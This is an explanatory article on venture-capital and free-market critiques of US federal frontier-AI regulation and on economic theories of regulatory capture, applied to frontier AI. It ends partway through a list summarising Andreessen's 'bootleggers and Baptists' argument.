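# Free-Market and Venture-Capital Critiques of Federal AI Regulation, and the Charge of Regulatory Capture

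## Who the critics are and which federal policies they oppose

Federal regulation of artificial intelligence became a political issue in the United States in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The dispute centers on frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, and on the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters of regulation want the government to require safety tests, outside audits or accident reports. A loose alliance of venture capitalists, free-market policy groups and government officials opposes most such requirements.

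The critics argue that existing law is enough, that the technology is too young to regulate, and that policy made in the White House favors the largest companies. Many also accuse the leading AI companies of asking for regulation in order to shut out rivals. Economists call this regulatory capture, which occurs when a special interest steers regulation, in law or in practice, away from the public interest and toward its own. The type alleged here is entry-barrier capture, in which incumbents (established firms) obtain rules that keep competitors out. In another type, which scholars call corrosive capture, an industry persuades the government to weaken, drop or ignore rules. The critics are themselves open to this second charge, since they too have money at stake and friends in government.

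### The forms of federal policy

Federal documents on AI range from those that bind every company in the country to those that bind nobody outside the government. A statute has the most force. Both chambers of Congress pass it, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. It can impose duties and penalties on private companies and preempt (displace) state law, and it lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. A statute would be the ordinary way to create AI licensing, a requirement to get government permission before building or releasing a model.

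Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency. The agency usually publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version, which binds companies much as a statute does. Companies can challenge the rule in court, for example by arguing that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Repealing a rule normally requires repeating this procedure, but an administration that dislikes a rule can stop enforcing it. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

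An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021), and a later president can generally revoke it. President Biden signed his order on AI on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An order can still affect companies when it tells an agency to use powers the agency already has. Under Biden, AI developers had to share safety test results with the government, but the Trump administration canceled that requirement (Associated Press). Trump's own order on frontier models invites developers to submit models for review before release and states that it does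 not authorize mandatory licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Export-control directives work faster than any of these. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. On June 12, 2026, it sent one to Anthropic, requiring a license before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the controls stayed in place until June 30. Trump had signed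 the order disclaiming licensing ten days before the letter. The disclaimer did not bar the letter, because it limits only what agencies may do under that order, and the letter rested on export law. It is less clear that export law reaches this far. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions in which the department had treated remote access to software as something other than an export.

Voluntary agreements are the least binding kind of policy, since no regulator can fine a company merely for breaking one. Trump called the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some critics still fear voluntary programs nearly as much as compulsory ones, because companies may feel pressure to comply, if only to stay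 on good terms with a government that can also make demands by letter.

### How a venture fund earns money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments. It buys shares in young companies and tries to sell them at a large profit within about ten years, usually when a startup lists on the stock market or a bigger company buys it. The firm typically charges its investors about 2% of the fund each year and keeps about 20% of the profit.

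Most startups return little or nothing, so a venture fund depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a firm invests $100 million in twenty startups, $5 million each. Fifteen fail, four return the original stake, and one returns fifty times the stake. The fund ends up with $270 million, and the firm's 20% share of the profit is $34 million. If a rule delays or confines the one winner so that it returns only fifteen times the stake, the fund ends up with $95 million, a loss, and the firm gets no share of profit. Compliance costs of $200,000 per startup would total only $4 million. In this example, an investor would lose far more from a rule that held back the one winner than from paperwork.

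Paperwork can also hurt a small company by taking up the time of people it cannot spare. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument in a podcast interview, *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025). He had earlier worked at Meta, where the policy team grew from about a dozen people to several hundred. Some companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio, by contrast, have no policy staff or general counsel, so an audit or impact assessment falls on the people who should be building the product.

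Rules on open-weight models affect a fund less directly. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify them. Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more than an ordinary startup can raise, but a startup can download an open-weight model and adapt it, and no supplier can later raise the price or cut off access. However, a developer cannot recall published weights or monitor how people use them. It would struggle to comply with a law that required it to monitor users or shut a model down, and it might stop publishing weights. Startups would then pay more for their main input, and their investors would earn less.

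Venture firms' interests do not align entirely with those of small companies. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, as well as in Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Some of the gain from light regulation also has little to do with competition between startups and incumbents. The Associated Press reported that founders and funders at investor events in San Francisco in October 2026 said the government's hands-off approach would raise profits at companies building AI for defense and security.

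### The investors and the policy groups

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has the most explicit political program of the critics. Its founders set it out in their manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They call bad government policy the greatest threat to "little tech", their name for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. They argue that a successful startup grows dominant, then enters politics and secures laws that keep out the next startup. They promise to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. The firm's head also advises Trump on science and technology.

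Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark and an investor in Uber and Zillow, made the best-known version of the capture charge in a September 2023 conference talk called "2,851 Miles", after the distance from Silicon Valley to Washington. In *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, Mollman (2023) describes how Gurley had the audience shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. Gurley drew partly on Benchmark's investment in Tropos Networks, whose technology let cities offer free wireless internet. By his account, Verizon and Comcast then lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for bills to protect themselves against it. He expected the same in AI, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate for regulation that May.

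Gurley credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from the capital. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who admires Gurley, thought keeping that distance was bad advice for any startup entering a market that the government already regulates. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, Blank (2023) treats Gurley's talk as two separate arguments, one about regulatory capture in general and one about premature rules for AI.

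David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Craft Ventures, was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, according to the date in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). By September he chaired the president's council of science advisers. While czar, he described the job as a bridge that would bring the technology industry's point of view to Washington. In May 2026, after leaving the czar post, Sacks telephoned Trump and stopped an order on voluntary model review about three hours before the signing ceremony, according to officials cited in Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). He reportedly told Trump that the industry worried voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later.

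The policy groups depend on donations and, unlike venture investors, earn nothing when a startup succeeds. In 2023 Vox named the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as probably the leading voices in Washington for people wary of AI mandates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is also wary of them. These groups argue that mandates slow progress and that powerful firms end up shaping them, an argument that is older than AI and would apply to nearly any industry.

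The investors' case is narrower. Perault asks for conditions in which small companies can compete, wants vigorous enforcement of consumer-protection and civil-rights law, and accepts that states may have room to pass new laws in those fields. A rule with a coverage threshold applies only above a set level of computing power, revenue or capability. A threshold that exempted every startup would answer much of the investors' case but not the general case against mandates. Perault doubts that such a threshold would be easy to set, because AI startups often raise large sums at the outset and so look bigger than they are.

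Free-market groups do not always want the government to do less. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, attacked the administration's handling of frontier models in mid-2026 as "vibe policymaking". Bailey (2026) complains in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the country has no reliable way to measure frontier risk and no institution built to do it.

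### The three arguments and the charge of capture

Critics who rely on existing law argue that the statutes on unfair trade, discrimination and competition contain no exception for AI. Perault wants the government to police harmful uses of AI rather than regulate the development of models. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks adds that product liability already gives developers a strong reason to be careful. Both lean toward ex post rules, which apply after harm occurs, over ex ante rules such as testing duties, which apply before it.

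Sacks argues against heavily regulating AI while the technology is young. In remarks quoted in FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*, he said the United States would not have come to dominate the internet if it had met the technology's early years with hundreds of fearful regulations. A year later, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said he saw very little evidence for an imminent catastrophe and warned that the country could lose its lead if it created an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves drugs.

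Critics of executive policy argue that informal dealings favor the few large developers that can negotiate standards with the White House over startups, which mostly cannot. Officials who help select "trusted partners" for early access to a model also decide who gets a head start. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede this drawback, even though they supported the order that Sacks stopped.

The critics' charge of regulatory capture is that frontier developers exaggerate danger to obtain rules that only they can afford, and disparage open models because those models threaten them. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and a co-founder of the company called the accusation perplexing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for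 slower development in September 2026, Sacks answered that the two companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission.

### Main federal steps, May 2023 to December 2026

- May 2023: Altman asks a Senate committee to regulate AI and proposes licensing.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including outside testing, as Vox reported.
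- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order on the first day of a second term.
- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan and Trump signs three related orders, which Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* summarizes.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, the subject of Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
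- March 2026: The White House sends Congress a framework for national AI legislation.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary review of frontier models.
- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department imposes export controls on two Anthropic models and lifts them on June 30.
- July 23, 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, with audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.
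- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with the margins in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
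- December 3, 2026: The six companies agree to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- December 4, 2026: Lawmakers have several bills and drafts but no consensus, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI exists.

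## Economic theories of regulatory capture

For much of the twentieth century, economists explained regulation mainly as a remedy for market failure. In this account, the government steps in when a monopolist overcharges, when buyers cannot judge whether a drug is safe, or when a factory's smoke harms its neighbors. Den Hertog's *General Theories of Regulation* (1998) also lists public goods and market outcomes that society finds undesirable. Advocates of AI safety rules usually make the same kind of argument, that a developer bears only part of the losses from an accident and so spends too little on preventing one.

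This public-interest theory is a plausible account of what a government ought to do. It describes what governments actually do only if legislators and agencies try to serve the public, and capture theory began as an attack on that assumption.

### Stigler on what industries want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He regarded plainly burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. Stigler is now closely associated with the idea of "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

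Stigler started from the power to coerce, which only the state has. An industry can use that power in four ways. It can seek a cash subsidy, as airlines did, collecting $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments through 1968. It can ask for control over who enters the market. It can try to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. Or it can get the government to enforce a price that its firms could not maintain by themselves.

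Industries with political power often prefer control over entry, even though cash looks like the best of these benefits. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. A cash payment of half that would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new firm. The quotas protected existing refiners. Stigler concluded that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

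He gave examples from three industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Federal deposit insurers had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. The number of licensed interstate truck and bus operators fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though freight traffic grew greatly and thousands of applicants sought licenses each year.

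Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they rarely get one. The quotas' $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, too little to justify studying oil policy, let alone organizing against it, while a refiner had millions at stake. Elections also bundle hundreds of issues, so a voter who dislikes the quotas may still back a candidate who supports them. Parties need votes and money, and an industry that wants regulation must supply both. A legislator who turns down ten industries gives all ten a reason to finance an opponent.

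Organizing is difficult for the industry too, because a firm that contributes nothing to the lobbying still benefits from it. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries overcome this problem more easily, since each of a few large firms gains enough to justify contributing.

Stigler tested the argument on limits that states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors were statistically significant and together explained about half of the variation between states. The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker, and road quality was not significant. He also looked at when states began to license occupations, but admitted that those results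 were not robust, since more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant.

Stigler found that regulation can favor small firms, contrary to the popular version of the theory, in which it always favors the biggest. When the government handed out the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler considered this typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. His theory therefore implies that "little tech" could capture a regulator as well.

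### Peltzman on why no group gets everything

Regulators generally set prices below what a monopolist would choose, which is hard to explain if the industry gets the policy it wants, as in Stigler's account. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, offered an explanation in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He modeled a politician who wants as much support as possible and must get it from both the industry and consumers.

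Let p be the price of the product and π the industry's profit, which depends on the price. The politician chooses p to maximize support:

M(p, π(p))

Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, so M_p is negative. Support rises with profit, because the industry repays its friends, so M_π is positive. A small increase in price therefore changes support in two ways, directly through consumers and indirectly through profit. By the chain rule, the total change is M_p + M_π·π_p, where π_p is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. At the politician's best price a small change in either direction gains nothing, so

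M_p + M_π·π_p = 0

At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak and π_p is zero, so a small price cut barely reduces the industry's profit. Consumers save on every unit they buy. Because M_p is negative, the cut gains the politician support. The best price for the politician is therefore below the monopoly price.

A small increase above the competitive price moves money from buyers to sellers almost dollar for dollar. The politician will allow it if sellers reward a dollar gained more strongly than buyers punish a dollar lost. This assumption about politics does not follow from the algebra, but Stigler's argument about organization gives a reason to expect it to hold. If consumers were as well organized as producers, the price could stay at the competitive level.

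Suppose a product costs $20 to make, buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and a dollar of benefit to consumers brings the politician 40% as much support as a dollar of profit. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60. The extra support from a small price increase is (120 − 2p) − 0.4(100 − p), which equals zero at $50. The industry earns only $100 less at this price than at the monopoly price, and consumers gain $450.

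In the same example, the politician gains nine times as much support by raising a competitive industry's price from $20 to $50 as by cutting a monopolist's price from $60 to $50. This may help explain why governments regulated trucking, which had thousands of firms and was not a natural monopoly.

In Peltzman's model, capture is a matter of degree. Even a politician who cares only about political support gives consumers something, so a concession to them does not show that the industry lacked influence. This also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels is consistent with some balance of political influence between consumers and the industry.

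### Laffont and Tirole on what the regulator knows

Neither Stigler nor Peltzman explained how an agency could favor an industry without being stopped by the legislature that controls its budget. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained this by differences in what each party knows, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), which had circulated as a working paper in 1988. In their model, Congress wants to regulate a firm but does not know whether the firm's costs are low or high. The firm does know, and an agency investigates and sometimes finds out.

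In Laffont and Tirole's model, a low-cost firm wants to pass for a high-cost one because Congress would then pay it more than it needs. If the agency finds out and reports the truth, the firm loses that extra money. The agency cannot fabricate evidence, but it can hide what it found and report that the investigation was inconclusive, and the firm is willing to pay for that silence. Laffont and Tirole thought outright bribes were uncommon, and that officials were more often influenced by the hope of a later job in the industry, by friendships, or by the wish to avoid public criticism from the firm. The firm can also help elected politicians who have influence over the agency.

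A firm may have to spend $2 on such favors to give an official something worth $1. At that rate, a firm that gains $10 million from the agency's silence can offer it benefits worth up to $5 million. Congress must therefore make an honest report worth at least $5 million more to the agency than a report of having found nothing. In general, the reward for honesty must be at least Φ/(1 + λ), where Φ is the firm's gain from silence and λ is the extra cost of passing a dollar of value to the agency.

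Congress can also reduce the amount at stake by reimbursing more of the firm's costs, so that a low-cost firm gains less from posing as a high-cost one. But a firm that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them. The possibility of capture can therefore make regulation less efficient even if no official ever favors a firm.

The model also changes Stigler's account of which groups win. A group's influence depends on what it wants as well as on how much it will pay, because the agency exercises power by withholding information from Congress. Groups that benefit when Congress is uninformed therefore have an advantage over groups that need it to be informed. In one version, environmentalists want a polluting firm to produce less, and output falls when Congress is poorly informed. The firm also wants Congress poorly informed, because it then keeps more profit. Laffont and Tirole call the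 two "objective accomplices", and stronger environmentalists increase the firm's profit. This result depends on the firm being essential, because if Congress can shut it down, pressure from environmentalists may hurt it.

This model assumes that Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledged was an oversimplification. It explains how an honest legislature can end up with a captured regulator, but it does not cover cases where industry has already won over the legislature.

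### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may gain from a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy in its title with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that uses predatory pricing loses money immediately, and faster than its smaller victim, in the hope of profits that may never come. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, because a rival with higher costs sells less even if it stays in business. It also doesn't require the large firm to have more cash than its victim. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard might exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

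By their test, the large firm profits from the rule if, at its existing output, the market price rises by more than any increase in its own average cost. The price rises because the rule raises the small firms' costs, and how far it rises depends partly on the customers. If they will leave the market rather than pay more, the price cannot rise and the strategy fails. If they have few alternatives, much of the small firms' extra cost is passed on in the price, and the large firm collects the higher price on everything it sells.

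Salop and Scheffman focused mainly on costs that grow with output, but many regulatory costs are fixed. An audit or a legal department costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. A fixed cost does not by itself give a firm a reason to charge more, but it can determine whether the firm stays in the market. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can profit from a fixed cost that falls equally on everyone, provided the cost drives out a competitor.

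In a standard textbook market, for example, three identical firms might each earn $225 million before fixed costs, while two would each earn $400 million. With fixed costs of $150 million per firm, three firms make $75 million each. If a rule raises fixed costs to $225 million per firm and one firm leaves, the remaining two make $175 million each, more than twice what they made before. A firm will want such a rule only if it expects to survive. An established company facing startups can often predict this, while identical firms cannot easily know in advance which of them will leave.

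#### A compliance cost of $10 million

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for one with $20 million. The smaller company will probably close or sell itself unless investors cover the cost in the hope that it will grow.

The large company also pays $10 million, so it gains from the rule only if weaker competition adds more than that to its profit. Suppose it keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. If the small company closes and all its customers switch to the large one, the large one earns another $5 million and is still $5 million worse off. If the rule closes ten such companies and half of their customers switch, it earns another $25 million, or $15 million after compliance costs. If it can also raise its prices, an increase of 0.1% with no loss of customers covers the whole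 cost of the rule.

The large company may care more about future competition than about the sales it loses to small rivals today. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of the startups would eventually take $1 billion a year of its sales. The expected loss of profit is $12.5 million a year, so preventing it would be worth more than the rule costs, ignoring the delay before the loss occurs. An incumbent that considers its rivals harmless does not have this reason to want the rule.

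Lawmakers can change this calculation with a coverage threshold. If they exempt companies with revenue under $500 million, the burden looks like this:

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | None |
| $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

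The heaviest burden now falls on companies just above the threshold, which may be the $10 billion company's most serious challengers. They pay twenty times as large a share of their revenue as it does. The jump in cost also discourages growth. A company with a 20% profit margin makes about $100 million just below the threshold, and after paying for compliance it does not reach that profit again until its revenue is $550 million. Until then, it would do better to stay below the threshold or sell itself, perhaps to the incumbent. Lawmakers could soften the jump by phasing the duties in.

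Regulation may still affect exempt startups indirectly. A startup that builds on a covered company's model may face higher prices or stricter terms, and its investors will account for the costs it will bear if it succeeds. But an eventual cost of 2% of revenue would deter a startup far less than an immediate cost of 50%.

The exemption also weakens the large company's motive to ask for the rule, because the company still pays $10 million but the rule no longer removes its smallest rivals. If it continues to ask for the rule, it may want to hold back midsize challengers, bind competitors its own size, or head off a stricter law, or it may believe the rule is needed.

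### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants to handicap its rivals can hardly say so in public. The economist Bruce Yandle, who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, thought such companies usually rely on more respectable allies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled going to Washington expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some companies feared he might succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

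The economist Bruce Yandle named his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later applied the theory to AI.

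Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle stressed that the two groups care about different parts of a law. Baptists might have accepted a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, since they wanted fewer sellers and just as many drinkers. To find the bootleggers behind a rule, Yandle searched its details for requirements to use a particular technology, grandfather clauses that spare existing plants, and stricter standards for newcomers.

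His favorite example was a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act that required every new coal-fired power plant, even one burning low-sulfur coal, to install costly scrubbers that remove sulfur from smoke. Most environmental groups welcomed it. So did interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, because a power company that had to install a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each power company choose the cheapest way to reduce sulfur emissions.

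Protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s made timber scarcer. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while federal restrictions put more than five million acres of public forest off limits to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81% from a year earlier.

Such a profit does not show that the company brought about the restrictions, much less that the owls needed no protection. The theory explains how a coalition wins, but the bootleggers' motives cannot settle whether the Baptists are right about the harm. Coalitions can also form to remove rules. The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applied the theory to a deregulatory administration and found the pattern universal, though the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations.

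### Deregulation and other objections to Stigler

The Civil Aeronautics Board was one of Stigler's best examples, but seven years after his article Congress voted to phase it out. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, over the opposition of most of the large carriers. In 1980 Congress opened up interstate trucking, against the wishes of the established haulers and the Teamsters union. On a simple reading of Stigler, these groups should have won, because they were concentrated and were defending valuable privileges against millions of scattered consumers.

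In 1983, Yandle accepted that regulation had protected these firms and noted that some airline executives still wanted the old uniform fares back. He attributed deregulation to changes in the value of regulation. Higher energy prices made roundabout truck routes and empty return trips more expensive, and populations moved away from the old routes. In telecommunications, microwave and satellite technology opened businesses that the rules barred even AT&T, the protected monopolist, from entering. Yandle also credited published research and reformers such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the airline board, and concluded that ideas and individuals make a difference.

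This defense is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the theory. A theory that attributes the arrival of regulation to powerful interests and its removal to changed circumstances can explain almost anything afterwards but predict very little. Richard Posner, a legal scholar sympathetic to the Chicago economists, had noticed a similar weakness early on. His *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research offered to support it.

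Another difficulty is that regulation changed. Stigler wrote mostly about agencies that controlled prices and entry in a single industry. Later rules on health, safety and the environment apply across many industries, and companies usually fight them. Posner eventually concluded that the word "capture" had lost its meaning, because firms now try to weaken regulation far more often than they try to use it against competitors.

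Stigler's argument does not imply that society would be better off without regulation, because a distorted rule may still prevent more harm than it causes. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

### Carpenter and Moss on kinds of capture and how to prove it

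Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, tried to rebuild the theory on firmer evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they complained that observers too often treat a plausible story of capture as proof and then demand that the government abolish the agency.

They also distinguished entry-barrier capture, the kind in Stigler's examples, from corrosive capture, in which firms escape rules instead of seeking them. In the book's final chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common.

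Their definition of capture is hard to meet. Anyone who alleges capture has to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to cause it. Wallach quotes this last condition in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* as the "intent and action of the industry itself".

Many well-known examples of regulatory capture do not establish that capture occurred. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to come around to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but it is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not of what the commission later did.

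In other cases the missing element is intent or action. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust after paying to comply. He inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because the public supported it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

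A charge of regulatory capture can misjudge what the public interest was. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians long blamed existing stations that wanted to keep rivals off the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of such influence. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision, since new frequencies would have raised costs and made reception worse.

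Even a regulator that consistently sides with industry may not be captured. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the book, shows that when a subject is complex enough, an honest regulator must rely on the companies for expertise, and its decisions will tend to suit them. This may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. The standard is harder to apply to what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's outlook and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Such influence leaves little evidence of a deal, so the industry's intent may be hard to prove even where the influence is real.

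The standard protects against false accusations, but it will probably let some real capture go unproven. Each side can also define the public interest to suit its own case. A law's stated purpose offers one way to judge it, but an essay in ProMarket points to the lack of agreed measures of capture and of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias.

Proving that a rule has been captured does not settle whether to abolish it. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the rule remains worth having and strong if it does not. If any net benefit is enough to justify a rule, capture is weak as long as the rule's benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus the harm that capture adds. Suppose a testing requirement brings benefits of $100 million and costs $60 million. If lobbying distorts it in ways that do $15 million of harm, the public still gains $25 million, and lawmakers should repair the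 rule. If the harm is $50 million, the public loses $10 million, and lawmakers should remove either the distortion or the rule.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Where it is corrosive, repeal would complete the industry's weakening of regulation, and replacing the agency with a tougher one may be the better remedy. The Interior Department did this with the Minerals Management Service, its offshore drilling regulator, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that even this agency, a standard example of capture, was a more complicated case, because voters and legislators had also pushed it to favor the industry and Congress had given it goals that could conflict.

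## Why theorists expect, or doubt, capture of frontier AI regulation

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof suits existing regulation. For frontier AI, theorists mostly have to predict whether capture will occur by asking if the industry resembles others that captured their regulators.

### Features of the industry that invite capture

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which draws on his work, lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Metcalf also cites the high stakes.

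Only a few companies build frontier models, which by Stigler's reasoning makes it easier for them to lobby together. But his theory also depends on the people and firms harmed by regulation being scattered. Those likely to be harmed by an entry barrier in AI include venture firms and makers of open-weight models, which have a great deal to lose and can afford their own lobbyists.

Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who lack expertise and turn to the firms they want to regulate. In Laffont and Tirole's model, such dependence is valuable to a company. A company could exaggerate a danger to get a rule that excludes rivals, or hide a danger to escape a rule.

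Because AI changes rapidly, officials continue to depend on the companies for help with each new generation of models. Rapid change also makes a legal barrier less durable, since a rule designed around one way of building models may not cover the next.

High stakes increase what a company would pay for a favor. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of private AI regulators, warns that if being first to market is valuable enough, companies' rewards to a regulator may outweigh any incentive the government offers. But high stakes also attract public attention. Metcalf's paper cites surveys showing 62% to 79% support for AI regulation, whereas voters in Stigler's example had little reason to think about oil quotas. Attention makes a blatant favor riskier for a politician, but voters who want action on AI are unlikely to notice a favor written into a grandfather clause.

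These features make it likely that companies will influence frontier regulation, but they are weak evidence of whether companies would use that influence to tighten or loosen the rules.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, expects them to tighten the rules. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applies Yandle's theory roughly as follows:

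1. Some advocates of AI rules sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. These are the Baptists.
2. The heads of AI companies would make more money if regulation protected a small cartel from startups and open-source competitors. These are the bootleggers.
3. When Baptists and bootleggers campaign for the same law, the bootleggers usually get what they want.
4. The campaign for AI regulation is a coalition of this kind.

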